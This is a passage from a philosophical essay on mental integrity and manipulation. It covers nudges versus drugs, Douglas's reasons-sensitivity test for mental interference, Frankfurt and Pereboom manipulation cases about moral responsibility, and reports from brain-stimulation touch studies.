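He then imagines a cafeteria that sprays the air with a safe drug that gives customers a mild desire for the flavors found in vegetables. This seems worse than moving the vegetables. But chemistry was already influencing what the customers wanted. The hormone angiotensin II affects their thirst, low blood sugar makes them hungry and impatient, and early pregnancy can cause cravings. The spray replaces some chemical influences with others, so the defense appears to apply to it too.

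One objection is that the staff release the drug on purpose, while no one intends the influence of blood sugar. But nudges are also deliberate, and often replace an accidental arrangement of food with a planned one. Some critics of nudging, including Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, think the intention matters a great deal, because deliberately shaping a person's choice imposes someone else's will on them. Defenders of nudging cannot use that argument against the spray without also rejecting nudges.

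They might say instead that a drug creates a stronger desire, or one that feels different. Douglas answers that the dose could be small, and that nudges also vary in strength, since a salad at eye level may tempt people more than the bottled water that would otherwise have been there.

A more promising reply is that the spray, unlike the shelf, seems to infringe the right to bodily integrity. Douglas points out that philosophers usually derive this right from a deeper one, such as a right to personal autonomy, which critics say nudges infringe. Defenders reply that a nudge respects autonomy if the public knows such methods exist, people can easily avoid it, and it does not exploit irrationality. The spray could meet the same conditions. The government could announce that some cafeterias use it, and customers who objected could ask the staff and eat elsewhere. Douglas thinks the spray would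 still seem wrong, and he leaves open whether anyone can show why.

A companion paper, *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* (Douglas, 2022), extends the argument to defenses of nudging that appeal to rationality. Levy has argued that nudges can give people reasons, and Andreas Schmidt has argued that they need not exploit or undermine rationality. Douglas contends that if Levy and Schmidt are right, some brain interventions without consent also pass these tests.

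None of this shows that using the spray is acceptable. Douglas leaves defenders of nudging free to concede that some nudges wrong people, which seems their best response. To be charitable to them, he counts two influences as different in kind only if the difference matters morally. That makes the second premise hard to deny, but nobody can establish the first without already knowing whether it matters morally that an influence is deliberate. If it does, using a system to find the screen layout that will make a particular person buy something needs a justification, just as using the spray does.

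### Equal standards and unequal risks

Two methods can be held to the same moral standard and still carry very different risks. Levy's principle applies only when other things are equal, and with brain surgery they usually aren't. The philosopher Joel Anderson defends a similar principle with the example of a woman who can use either a handheld device or an implant to hear otherwise inaudible frequencies. He thinks it makes no moral difference in itself whether the device is inside her body. But as Heinrichs notes, neither Anderson nor Levy ignores the dangers of invasive procedures, and a safer method is preferable if it achieves the same effect. The woman would therefore have a good reason to choose the handheld device.

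Direct interventions may also change more than intended. Some American states and European countries use drugs that lower sex offenders' testosterone, and Fuselli points out that these suppress sexual desire in general, including lawful desires. Supporters of brain stimulation expect it to be more selective and easier to reverse. It may well be, although electrodes are not perfectly selective either.

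Levy, by contrast, argues that indirect influences threaten autonomy far more often and far more deeply than direct ones, and will for the foreseeable future. He concludes that the distinction is not useful even as a rule of thumb for spotting problematic interventions. He is surely right about "more often", since nearly everyone encounters advertising and few people have electrodes in their brains. Stimulation through the scalp is also a poor tool for covert influence. When Heinrichs reviewed it in 2017, its effects were small and unreliable, and finding the right target ideally required a brain scan.

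"More deeply" is harder to establish, because it would require comparing what each method can do to one person, and the number of people exposed to advertising does not measure that. A rare method can also deserve stricter rules per use, just as countries regulate surgery more strictly than diet even though bad diets harm more people. A regulator who accepted the parity principle could still require clinical trials for an implant and none for a chatbot, provided the reason was something like the danger of infection or the difficulty of switching the implant off.

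## The view that what matters is whether an influence responds to reasons

Good news can cheer a person up, and so can an electric current. Bublitz and Merkel would distinguish the two by their route into the brain, while Levy would judge them alike if they had the same effects. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas looks instead at how the influence produces its effect inside the person. Good news gives someone a reason to be cheerful, and the cheerfulness will probably fade if the news turns out to be false, whereas the current works whether or not the person has a reason to be cheerful.

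According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's official summary of *Protecting Minds* (*New open access book 'Protecting Minds'*, 2026), people have a right against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that do not respond to the reasons for or against being in the new state. Dark clouds, for example, are a reason to believe that it will rain.

A rough test of whether a process responds to reasons is whether its result would have been different if the reasons had been different. Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, applies this test to a man called Jarvis, whose stress hormones spike when a neighbor truthfully warns him that a lion is loose. His hormones would probably have risen less if he had known that the neighbor was a prankster or that the lion was a tame cub. A magnetic field aimed at his adrenal glands would have raised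 them whatever he knew. Douglas treats the test only as a guide. He prefers to define a process as sensitive to reasons to the degree that reasons actually helped to cause its result.

Both conditions are needed. A loved one who sincerely calls someone a disappointment may devastate them, but as Zohny and colleagues point out, nobody thinks people have a right not to hear it. Other influences are too slight to count. The size of an alteration may depend on how important the altered state was, and Douglas (2026), in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, suggests two ways a state can be important. Many other states may depend on it, as with a belief that science is reliable, or the person may care about it, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago.

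### The argument from cases

The book's first argument starts from intuitions about wrongful influence. Its fullest earlier version is in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, which uses the case of Lucien, the gloomy man whose housemate stimulates his brain while he sleeps. It is not enough to say that Lucien never had a chance to refuse. People also change a stranger's state of mind without asking when they compliment his clothes, and they don't wrong him. So Lucien must have some deeper right, and Douglas looks for it by changing the story until each rival explanation fails:

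- The housemate may have reduced Lucien's control over his mood. But suppose a brain tumor had already fixed his gloom at a level he could not change.
- Perhaps the housemate made Lucien's mood the product of someone else's interference. But suppose a barista had been putting a gloom-inducing drug in his coffee, so that it already was.
- The stimulation may have interfered with his reasoning or his goals. But suppose the drug makes him gloomy only in wordless dreams about clouds, which he never remembers, and the current only makes those dreams less gloomy.
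- Perhaps the wrong is purely physical. But suppose a similar current changed his neurons just as much without changing anything in his mind. That seems less serious, or at least a different kind of wrong.

This leaves a right against interference with the mind itself. The conclusion depends heavily on the dream case, so readers who don't think a slightly nicer forgotten dream wrongs anyone need not accept it. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) gives a simpler pair of cases that requires readers to accept less. A barista secretly gives one customer a mild antidepressant and another a mild asthma drug. The two drugs interfere with the body to a similar degree, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in a further way.

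These cases all involve currents or drugs, so a right against physical interference with the mind would cover them. Douglas adds a case that involves neither. The housemate plays the buzz of a lamp that was on when Lucien once got good news, and the association makes his dream happier. The sound enters through his ears and works through his own psychology, yet it seems to wrong him in much the same way as the current did. A test based on reasons can cover both cases, because neither influence gives Lucien any reason to feel better.

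### The argument from self-ownership

The second argument, according to the abstract of Douglas's book, is that people own themselves, so they own their minds, and owning a mind implies a right against interference with it. This offers a reason for the right, which the argument from cases lacked, since intuitions about Lucien can suggest that he has a right without explaining why. It will not persuade anyone who doubts that people own themselves. Like Bublitz and Merkel's appeal to self-ownership, it also doesn't establish which influences count as interference, so Douglas's theory uses its second condition for that.

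### What becomes of the two prisons

In 2018 Douglas could not explain why calming prisoners with a spray seemed worse than calming them with green walls. Under the new test, both count the same as influences on the mind, because neither gives a prisoner a reason to be calm. But the spray also enters his body, so it infringes two rights, while the walls infringe at most one. The same reasoning explains why the calming spray seemed worse than an antiviral spray, which interferes only with the body.

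This fits most of the intuitions Douglas started from, but the walls now need a justification too, an awkward result he had foreseen. The superintendent cannot say that their effect is too small to matter, because Douglas stipulated that they work as well as the spray. The abstract of Douglas's book says that the right covers "some" alterations made through reasons-insensitive processes, so some further condition might excuse the walls.

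### Why the line does not follow the direction of the signal

On this theory, brain stimulation without consent is the clearest infringement of the right, but some influences through an ordinary screen can infringe it too. One is subliminal imagery, which a video platform might use to build warm associations with a product. Another is the loot box, a randomized reward in a computer game. Unpredictable rewards keep players wanting more for longer than predictable ones, and this conditioning works whether or not a player has good reason to carry on. In *New Book*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's post announcing the book, Douglas says, slightly more cautiously, that the right "likely" covers both.

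Some signals written into the brain, however, pass the test. Zohny and colleagues compare three ways of getting someone to believe that the Earth is flat. A speaker could argue for it aloud, a device could produce the same words by stimulating the listener's auditory cortex, or a device could produce the belief directly, which no existing technology can do. Only the last gives the person no chance to assess the idea. The test therefore treats the stimulated words like spoken argument and unlike the directly produced belief, even though both devices write to the brain.

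The table applies the test to five influences, assuming that the person has not consented to them.

| Influence | Is the process sensitive to reasons? | Where the answer is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| A truthful touch signal from a prosthetic hand | Yes for the belief that the hand is holding something; unclear for the sensation | Whether a sensation can be sensitive to reasons at all |
| A false touch signal from the same hand | Yes for the belief, if the wearer can check it | Whether a process still passes when its input is false |
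| A mood change caused by deep brain stimulation | No | Whether choices the person later makes in that mood also fail |
| An argument from a chatbot | Yes, if its content does the persuading | How much of the effect comes from framing or style |
| Flattery from a chatbot | Partly | Whether the belief or the pleasant feeling does the work |

Flattery is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her business plan is brilliant. If she would stop believing this if she learned that the chatbot praises every plan, her belief is sensitive to reasons. But the compliment may also put her in a good mood and make her less critical of whatever the chatbot suggests next. That effect is more like the buzzing lamp's, because a compliment about a business plan is no reason to trust advice about tax.

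The chatbot's indifference to whether the plan is good does not count in this test. When Douglas discusses the body, the "means" of an alteration are the processes inside the person affected, and the summary of his theory of mind also concerns the processes through which a mental state changes. The test seems incomplete, since part of what people dislike about flatterers is that they would say the same thing to anyone.

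### Where a process begins and ends

Suppose someone secretly gives a mood-lifting drug to a gloomy person, who develops a passion for model trains over the next few days. Douglas uses this example to ask whether the wrong depends only on how important the gloom was or also on the new hobby, and he says he isn't sure. The example also poses a problem for the reasons test, because the drug lifted the gloom without giving the person any reason, but the person may have taken up model trains for good reasons, such as enjoying an afternoon at an exhibition.

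Every influence combines stages that respond to reasons with stages that don't. A spoken argument begins with sound striking an eardrum, which happens however bad the argument is. An influence can't fail the test merely because one stage is unresponsive to reasons, since every conversation would then fail. Nor can one responsive stage be enough to pass, because a company could then stimulate its users' appetites and argue that they still decided for themselves what to eat.

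Probably the best reply is to judge each alteration separately. The appetite fails the test even if the later choice of a sandwich passes. Since Douglas thinks sensitivity to reasons comes in degrees, the choice could also count as less sensitive the more the artificial appetite, rather than the person's reasons, caused it. That still requires a threshold for how much sensitivity is enough to pass. And because the test applies to each change in a person's mind, one device may produce some changes that pass and others that fail.

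### Sensations and false signals

A woman who feels pressure on a prosthetic fingertip doesn't weigh any evidence before she feels it. The same is true of a natural fingertip, and of seeing that a wall is green. If sensations are not the sort of thing people have reasons for, then turning on a light changes someone's mental state through a process that doesn't respond to reasons. Douglas could say that most such changes are too trivial to count, but restoring someone's sight with an implant isn't trivial. Consent would normally clear the surgeon of wrongdoing, though it seems odd that enabling someone to see a room should need the same excuse as chemically altering their mood.

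Alternatively, perception might count as responsive to reasons when it tracks the facts. A working prosthetic hand produces a feeling of pressure because it is touching something, and the feeling stops when the contact does. On this reading, the truthful signal is responsive to reasons even though it is a sensation, while the false one is not, since it would have occurred whether or not the hand was touching anything. The two signals could be electrically identical, so nobody could tell them apart by examining the stimulation alone.

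If the false signal convinces the wearer that she is holding a cup, however, that belief does respond to reasons, because she reached it sensibly and would give it up if she saw that her hand was empty. An ordinary lie works in the same way. If the neighbor had invented the lion, Jarvis would have reacted just as he did to the true warning, through a process that would still have responded to evidence that the neighbor was a prankster. The invented lion is harder to classify on Douglas's causal definition, because there was no real danger to cause Jarvis's reaction, only something he took to be a reason.

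*An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* puts deception in a gray area, along with threats, rhetorical techniques and framing. Douglas does not have to settle whether deception is interference, because he does not offer interference as a complete account of wrongful influence. A neuroscientist who secretly used stimulation to give someone a true and reasonable belief would be interfering with that person's mind, but would not be manipulating them on accounts that require manipulation to involve a mistake. A chatbot that lies may manipulate its users without interfering with their minds. They would have a complaint about the deception even if it did not impair their reasoning.

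### What consent changes

People can waive the right against mental interference, just as they waive the right against bodily interference when they agree to surgery. A patient who freely agrees to deep brain stimulation for depression is not wronged when her mood rises. But the process is equally insensitive to reasons whether she consents or is stimulated secretly.

For that reason, Zohny and colleagues don't use consent to decide whether a device threatens what they call mental integrity. In their view, an influence threatens it only if it bypasses reasoning and reliably leaves people feeling that their thoughts or emotions are not their own. Some Parkinson's patients have reported this feeling with deep brain stimulation, although how often the stimulation causes it is disputed. A patient might reasonably accept the feeling to control their symptoms, and have more autonomy overall. Zohny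 and colleagues want to be able to call this a loss even though nobody has wronged the patient.

Some people want to influence their own thoughts through a process that doesn't respond to reasons. In *Thinking What We Want*, Dore-Horgan and Douglas describe a woman with intrusive memories of a mugging, and imagine a device that detects such thoughts as they form and blocks them at the user's request. They argue that people have a right to seek this kind of control over their own minds without others hindering them. They limit the right because of people like their character Jon, who trains his brain to resist evidence that the planet is warming. Jon has agreed to everything, so he has no complaint about interference, but his beliefs have become less responsive to reasons.

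### Crutchfield's objection

Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, imagines a neighbor who cooks strongly scented food with the windows open, so that particles of it drift next door and up the occupant's nose. If people had a strict right against such intrusions, the neighbor could not cook as he liked at home, and a theory meant to protect liberty would end up "hog-tying" everyone. Crutchfield thinks "cognitive libertarians", who want strong protection for freedom of thought, face the same problem, because other people, stray stimuli and even other parts of the brain influence the mind all the time. A viewer's attitudes toward a piece of fruit can even affect what color it appears to be. Crutchfield argues that drugs and devices do nothing relevantly new, so any rule will either permit some of the neurotechnology these writers want to forbid or forbid ordinary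 life.

The target is a group of writers that includes Bublitz and Merkel, not the test in *Protecting Minds*. The test does identify a relevant difference between a drug and much of ordinary life, since conversation mostly works by giving people reasons. But it does not separate the drug from the smell of cooking, and Douglas raises a version of this problem himself. In his example, Octavia wears perfume on a date to make Pim feel attracted to her, and it works, although by stipulation it gives him no reason to be. Appealing to intention doesn't solve the problem, because she meant to attract him. Douglas presents the case as a problem about trespass on the body and leaves it unsolved. He had earlier raised the same worry about the mind.

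Other writers are more willing to accept a broad right. *The Right to Mental Autonomy Its Nature and Scope* holds that influencing someone's thinking is fully permissible only if the influence tries to engage their rational faculties, which rules out advertising and nudges that give no reasons. Douglas's right is less restrictive, since it covers only significant alterations and other considerations can outweigh it. But it still needs a threshold for significance, and a perfume that changes whom a person falls in love with has more than a trivial effect.

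Crutchfield's fallback is to rely on other rights. Placing an electrode without consent violates a person's right over their body, so the law can prohibit it without a special right over the mind. This covers most of the brain stimulation that worries people now. It works less well where a very small physical change has a large mental effect. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* raises this possibility. For example, a slight change to the settings of an implant someone had agreed to might alter how they felt about a brother or a job.

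## Whether a person controlled by a neurosurgeon acts freely

Suppose someone secretly adjusts a man's implant so that he comes to dislike his brother, and the man then cuts his brother out of his will. Whoever changed the settings has wronged him, but he may or may not have changed his will freely. Philosophers have discussed imaginary cases like this for more than fifty years, often with a neurosurgeon in control. They usually judge whether the person acted freely by asking whether he is morally responsible, meaning that he would deserve blame if the act was wrong and credit if it was good. If the route of an influence matters in itself, control through the brain should excuse people in cases where equally strong control by other means would not.

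### The controller who never steps in

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked a principle that almost everyone then accepted, that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined that a man called Black wants Jones to do something but would rather keep his own involvement hidden. Black waits until Jones is about to decide and predicts which way he will go, perhaps from a twitch in Jones's face that always comes before one kind of decision. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will make him decide the other way. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

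Jones could not have acted differently, because Black would have prevented it. Yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concluded that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Jones acted for his own reasons, so his inability to do otherwise does not excuse him.

The argument doesn't depend on how Black would have stepped in. Frankfurt suggests a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, and adds in a footnote that a machine or natural forces could take Black's place. If he is right, a person whose implant could override their decisions but never does is still responsible for those decisions, although they may have other complaints about the implant.

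Critics replied that Jones still has an alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would make Black intervene. John Martin Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it is too slight to matter. Suppose Jones will decide to kill someone only if he blushes first, and Black will intervene if he doesn't. Jones could have failed to blush, but that ability hardly explains why he is responsible for the murder.

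Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a harder objection. If the blush guarantees the decision, people who think that responsibility requires undetermined choices will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided otherwise after blushing. Derk Pereboom answers them in his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, by Fischer, Kane and colleagues. In his example, a man is thinking of cheating on his taxes, and a controller's device monitors him for an event that would have to happen before he could decide not to cheat. If the event never happens, he has no useful alternative, but nothing has guaranteed that he will cheat.

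Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that someone can accept Frankfurt's verdict on Jones and still believe that nobody is responsible if earlier causes settle everything people do. Pereboom holds both views. He thinks responsibility depends on where an act comes from, and he designed a series of cases to show it.

### Four versions of Professor Plum

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists believe that people could be responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Pereboom's four-case argument is against compatibilism. In every case, determinism is true and Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. Plum also meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. He acts on a desire that he endorses and could have resisted, and he would have refrained in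 some situations where he had different reasons.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain by a radio-like technology. In Pereboom's 2001 version they produce one brain state after another as he goes along. In the 2014 version they press a button once, just before he starts thinking, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee the decision.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life so that he will often reason selfishly. They do nothing further.
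3. Plum's community brings him up to reason selfishly.
4. Plum has no manipulators and no unusual upbringing. The past and the laws of nature lead him to reason selfishly and kill White.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control his brain. He then argues that no two neighboring cases in his series of four differ in a way that matters to responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. By the third case, nobody intervenes in Plum's brain, and by the fourth there are no manipulators, but Pereboom claims that Plum is still not responsible.

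*Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn, 2026) explains why Pereboom replaced continuous control with a single button press. Fischer, Alfred Mele and Kristin Demetriou had objected that a man whose every mental state comes from outside is no longer an agent. We could then learn little about ordinary people from his innocence. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson, 2015) argues that Pereboom did not need to give up the stronger version, but the button press is more useful here because it leaves most of Plum's mind alone.

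In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom compares the button to a bad smell, which can make people judge others more harshly, and to disappointing news, which can make them behave badly. Neither stops people from being agents. In his example, Plum needs 15 units of added egoism to decide on murder, and the neuroscientists supply exactly 15. If a journal had just accepted one of Plum's papers, or he had received a good pay rise, he would have needed 16 units and so would have spared White. Pereboom takes this to show that Plum still responds to reasons. The example is doubtful, because a pay rise seems more like a cause of a better mood than a reason not to kill a colleague.

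Comparing the button press to a smell suggests that Pereboom does not think Plum is excused because the influence acts directly on his brain. On Pereboom's account, both can leave agency intact, and the button excuses Plum because it makes his decision certain. But no real smell makes a murder certain, so readers who excuse Plum may be reacting to that certainty or to the people pressing the button.

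### Designed before birth or changed overnight

Mele's zygote argument removes the intervention in the brain. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) describe a goddess called Diana who wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. Using her knowledge of the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws, she creates a zygote that she knows will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up and deliberates like anyone else. Many people still judge that he is not responsible. Turyn finds that judgment much weaker than the one about Plum and the button, which seems right, since nothing interferes with Ernie's mind after it forms.

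Mele's other well-known cases concern people who wake up with someone else's values. Chuck enjoys killing people. He had mixed feelings about cruelty when he was younger, but he deliberately trained himself out of them. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's while she sleeps, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbor George. On reflection, she finds the desire fits her new values perfectly, and she kills him that afternoon.

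When they kill, Sally and Chuck have similar values and may be equally able to recognize and respond to reasons, yet many people blame Chuck and excuse Sally. If they are right, a person's responsibility depends on how their mind came to be as it is, as well as on its state when they act. The same seems to be true of credit. If the psychologists gave Chuck Sally's original values and he spent the next day on charitable work, many people would not give him credit for it.

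### Holding the victim responsible

Michael McKenna distinguishes two replies to manipulation arguments. The hard-line reply is that the victim is responsible, while the soft-line reply is that the victim differs from an ordinary person in some relevant way.

McKenna's own hard-line reply takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order, starting with the ordinary Plum. Someone with an open mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and so should suspend judgment. If neighboring cases don't differ, that person should also suspend judgment about Plum in the button case. Pereboom can hardly reject the steps between the cases, since his own argument uses them. Pereboom answers that neither side may assume that intuitions about ordinary cases are more trustworthy, and he concedes that his argument cannot show that a compatibilist with different intuitions is irrational.

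To make the hard line easier to accept, McKenna points to new parents and religious converts, some of whom change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. Other people still hold them responsible for what they do afterward. He adds that human intuitions developed in ordinary life and may be unreliable about professors who are controlled remotely. The comparison with converts is useful but imperfect, because a convert can usually weigh a new faith against at least some old convictions, whereas Sally has only Chuck's values to judge by.

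Hard-liners differ over how much responsibility the victim keeps. Frankfurt later wrote that the origin of the conditions behind a choice makes no difference to a person's freedom, which implies that Sally is as responsible as Chuck. McKenna has suggested that she is just as responsible for the killing but responsible for less overall, because Chuck is also responsible for his character. Others would blame Plum somewhat less than an ordinary murderer because they think the button made it harder for him to do the right thing.

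Patrick Todd uses that last concession to argue against compatibilism. If Diana's plan reduces Ernie's blame even slightly, and Ernie is no different from anyone else in a deterministic world, then determinism reduces everyone's blame. Some compatibilists reply that they could accept this and remain compatibilists, since people would still be responsible to some degree.

### Finding a difference between the cases

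Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory offers a soft-line reply. They hold that responsibility requires "guidance control". First, the mechanism that produces an act, such as ordinary deliberation, must respond to reasons, meaning that in at least some circumstances where the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, it would lead them to do otherwise. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which roughly means that they have come to endorse it by reflecting on themselves as an agent. Fischer thinks Plum fails this ownership condition when neuroscientists act on his brain directly and immediately, but can be responsible if they only programmed him at the start of his life.

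Pereboom compares the button press to ordinary influences such as a smell or bad news. A fan who behaves badly after the home team loses still uses his own practical reasoning, and Pereboom argues that Plum does too after the button press. If every momentary outside influence took that reasoning away, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Fischer and Ravizza also admit that a manipulator could cause someone to meet the ownership condition. The condition can explain why Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him from moment to moment, but it explains much less well why he wouldn't be responsible after a button press.

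Turyn draws a different line between the button and programming at birth, using an idea from the philosophy of dispositions. A fragile glass in thick packaging is still fragile, but the packaging "masks" its fragility, so the glass doesn't break when someone drops it. Similarly, Plum keeps his ability to decide based on reasons, but the button interferes with how he uses it. He still reaches a decision, but it is less his own doing than it looks, like the movement of a swimmer whom a current carries exactly where they would have swum. If Plum was programmed at birth, nothing masks his ability, because his decision comes entirely from the abilities he has.

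Turyn also counts stress, depression and a fan's disappointment as masks, though usually weaker ones than neural interventions. A mask does not excuse people who are responsible for it, such as those who get drunk before driving. On this account, a neurosurgeon's control and a bad mood differ in degree, which Fischer's ownership condition struggles to capture. But Turyn gives no way to measure how much of a decision came from a person's own abilities, so it is unclear how strong a mask must be to excuse someone completely.

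The weakness of soft-line replies is that an incompatibilist can try to invent a victim who meets any condition they add. Ernie's case is especially hard to explain for theories on which manipulation removes freedom by interfering with an existing mind.

Pereboom's side also faces a problem. Suppose that just before a manipulated woman decides to kill her neighbor, there was a small, undetermined chance that she would faint instead. Her decision wasn't determined, yet she still seems not to be responsible. This suggests that people are responding to the manipulation itself. Stephen Kearns argues that if manipulation removes responsibility, it is the difference that compatibilists were looking for, and that if it doesn't, Pereboom should be able to make his case without it. Pereboom answers that manipulation brings out a problem that people overlook in ordinary cases. He may be right, but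 his argument then depends heavily on the claim that nothing important changes between the button case and the later ones.

### Whether personal history matters

*Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) applies the debate to deep brain stimulation, though with imaginary patients. It starts from a case by Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman. Jane has devoted her life to relieving poverty. While she is under anesthesia, a neurosurgeon secretly gives her a new set of desires, and she wakes up a miser who wholeheartedly approves of being one.

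Sharp and Wasserman propose that people are fully responsible for acting on a trait only if they are competent and would not feel alienated from the trait after reflecting on how they acquired it. If Jane would be appalled to learn about the surgeon, she is not fully responsible for her stinginess. If the surgeon also made her unable to reject it whatever she found out, she would no longer be competent, so she still would not be fully responsible.

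In De Marco's counterexample, the surgeon also weakens, without removing, Sadie's dislike of acquiring desires in this way. She could still reject her miserliness on learning where it came from, but she wouldn't. She passes Sharp and Wasserman's test, yet she doesn't seem fully responsible. According to De Marco, this is because the surgeon bypassed her capacities for rational control, such as the ability to assess and revise her values. She can respond to reasons now, but she never had the chance to judge her new values by her old ones.

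People acquire many desires without exercising any control and are still responsible for acting on them, so bypassing someone's control does not by itself excuse them. Mele therefore sets a demanding condition for excusing someone completely. The values that led to the act must be recent and implanted by bypassing, and the person's earlier values, for which they were as responsible as anyone can be, would have kept them from even wanting to do such a thing. The person must also have had no alternatives except those that came from other implanted values. Sally could meet this condition, but someone who understood the operation and agreed to it beforehand would not, because the change would not have fully bypassed their control.

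These patients lose a whole set of values, but a smaller intervention gives a different result. In *Moral Responsibility and Interventions*, De Marco describes Joe, who took up gambling by choice and can often resist it, and Louie, a frugal father saving for a family trip to Disneyland. Dr. White, a neurosurgeon, wants to stop the trip. Suppose White gave Louie only a desire to gamble, no stronger than Joe's. Louie would still have his thrift and his love for his children, and he could weigh the urge against them. If he gambled the savings away, Mele's condition would not excuse him, because he had an alternative that came from his own values. He might deserve less blame than Joe, since he never chose to cultivate the habit, but White would have wronged him however much blame he deserved.

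White could also manipulate Louie by removing an attitude, such as his dread of losing money. In *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* (2021), De Marco argues that theories on which moral responsibility depends partly on how people acquired the attitudes behind an act need revising to cover deletion.

### A surgeon compared with a storm

De Marco and Cyr discuss Natalie, who gets the same murderous values as Sally from a strange electromagnetic storm over her house. Most of the reasons for excusing Sally also apply to Natalie. The storm changes her brain by bypassing her judgment, but nobody is using her. Bypassing theories can excuse both women for the same reason, but theories that excuse Sally because another agent controlled her have trouble explaining why Natalie should be excused. De Marco puts a 2009 article by Bublitz and Merkel in the second group, although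 their later legal argument relies on the difference between direct and indirect influence. Xiaofei Liu argues that natural-force cases instead favor theories that focus on the manipulator, which De Marco disputes.

Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, comes closest to treating the route of influence as important in itself. He argues that a directly manipulated process is not an exercise of the victim's intentional agency, because the causal chain runs through another agent in the wrong way. On this view, Plum does not intentionally kill when the button is used to manipulate him. But the argument depends on the other agent's involvement, and current in the brain is not enough, so people affected by a storm would have to be excused for some other reason.

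For bypassing theories, the neural route is a sign that the person's judgment may have been bypassed. Implanting values in a sleeping person's brain reliably bypasses their judgment, but hypnosis might do so too, and using brain stimulation to produce a feeling of touch on the fingertip need not. Turyn's theory similarly treats the route as one possible source of masks. For Frankfurt and Pereboom, the route is not even a sign. Frankfurt considers only how the person's mind is working when they act, and Pereboom considers whether causes beyond the person's control determined the decision.

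Intentional control can still differ from an accident in its effects. Eddy Nahmias points out that readers probably expect Plum's neuroscientists to raise the dose if he turned out to be more altruistic than they thought. Black is ready to correct Jones in the same way. A storm makes no such adjustments, so it might not have made a slightly kinder Natalie want to kill anyone. Pereboom removes this difference by stipulating that the technology cannot deliver more than 15 units. Without such a limit, an intentional controller leaves the victim fewer ways to escape the result, whether the control works through an electrode or through threats.

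## What people feel when electrodes deliver touch, sight or sound

Unlike Plum and Sally, who are imaginary, people with real electrodes in their brains can say what the current feels like. Their reports bear on whether a person can weigh a sensation from an electrode as evidence, like a sentence on a screen, or whether it arrives as something the person already believes. The studies are small, often with a single participant, and everyone in them knew that researchers were stimulating their brain or nerves.

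### A touch on a hand that nothing is touching

Surgeons have known since the 1930s that electric current applied to the surface of the brain can produce feelings in the body. In 1998 Ranulfo Romo and colleagues showed in monkeys that pulses to the touch cortex could imitate the flutter of a vibrating probe, according to the review *Neuroprosthetics*. But a monkey cannot describe a sensation, so researchers did not know what such pulses felt like until they tried them in people.

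In *Intracortical microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex*, Flesher, Collinger and colleagues (2016) tested intracortical microstimulation, which passes small currents through electrodes inside the cortex, in a person with a long-standing spinal cord injury. The electrodes were in the area that handles touch on the hand. The participant felt touches on the hand, including pressure, and many of them felt fairly natural. A stronger current made the touch feel stronger, and the sensations stayed much the same for months.

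The participant felt the touch on the hand, although the electrodes were in the brain and nothing was pressing on the skin. The participant did not have to work out where the touch was, so part of the interpretation happened before they could judge the sensation. But a misleading sensation does not have to produce a false belief. Someone in a stimulation experiment can feel a finger being pressed while knowing that it isn't, just as a straight stick looks bent in water even to people who know it is straight.

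Armenta Salas, Bashford and colleagues (2018), in *Proprioceptive and cutaneous sensations in humans elicited by intracortical microstimulation*, tested another volunteer more systematically. He was 32 and had been paralyzed for a year and a half. Over eight weeks, the researchers stimulated each of 96 electrodes for a second at a time, at eight strengths of current. A purple circle on a screen marked each stimulation. After a sound cue, he said whether he had felt anything and, if so, described the feeling in a word he chose himself and showed where it was on a map of the body.

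He felt something in 381 of 1,229 trials, and 46 of the electrodes produced at least one sensation. The researchers also mixed in trials with the same circle and sound but no current. He never reported a sensation in those, so the circle and sound alone were not enough to make him feel something. The researchers never delivered current without announcing it, so the experiment cannot show whether he would have mistaken the current for a real touch.

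### How natural the sensations are

About half of his descriptions were of ordinary contact: squeeze (25%), tap (17%), pinch and press (about 5% each). Another fifth described movement, usually of the arm to the right, forward or up. He also reported vibration (8%), blowing (7%) and goosebumps (3%). He said the sensations resembled those he had felt before his injury and were unlike the abnormal tingling he had felt since.

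These figures probably make the sensations sound more normal than they were. A single word like "squeeze" leaves out a lot, and most of the sensations faded soon after the current started. Armenta Salas and colleagues recorded the length of 359 sensations, and only 12 lasted for the full second of stimulation. They also describe the sensations in earlier human studies as mostly artificial, with words such as "tingling" and "buzzing", whereas Flesher and colleagues call many of theirs naturalistic. The two groups may disagree partly about what counts as natural.

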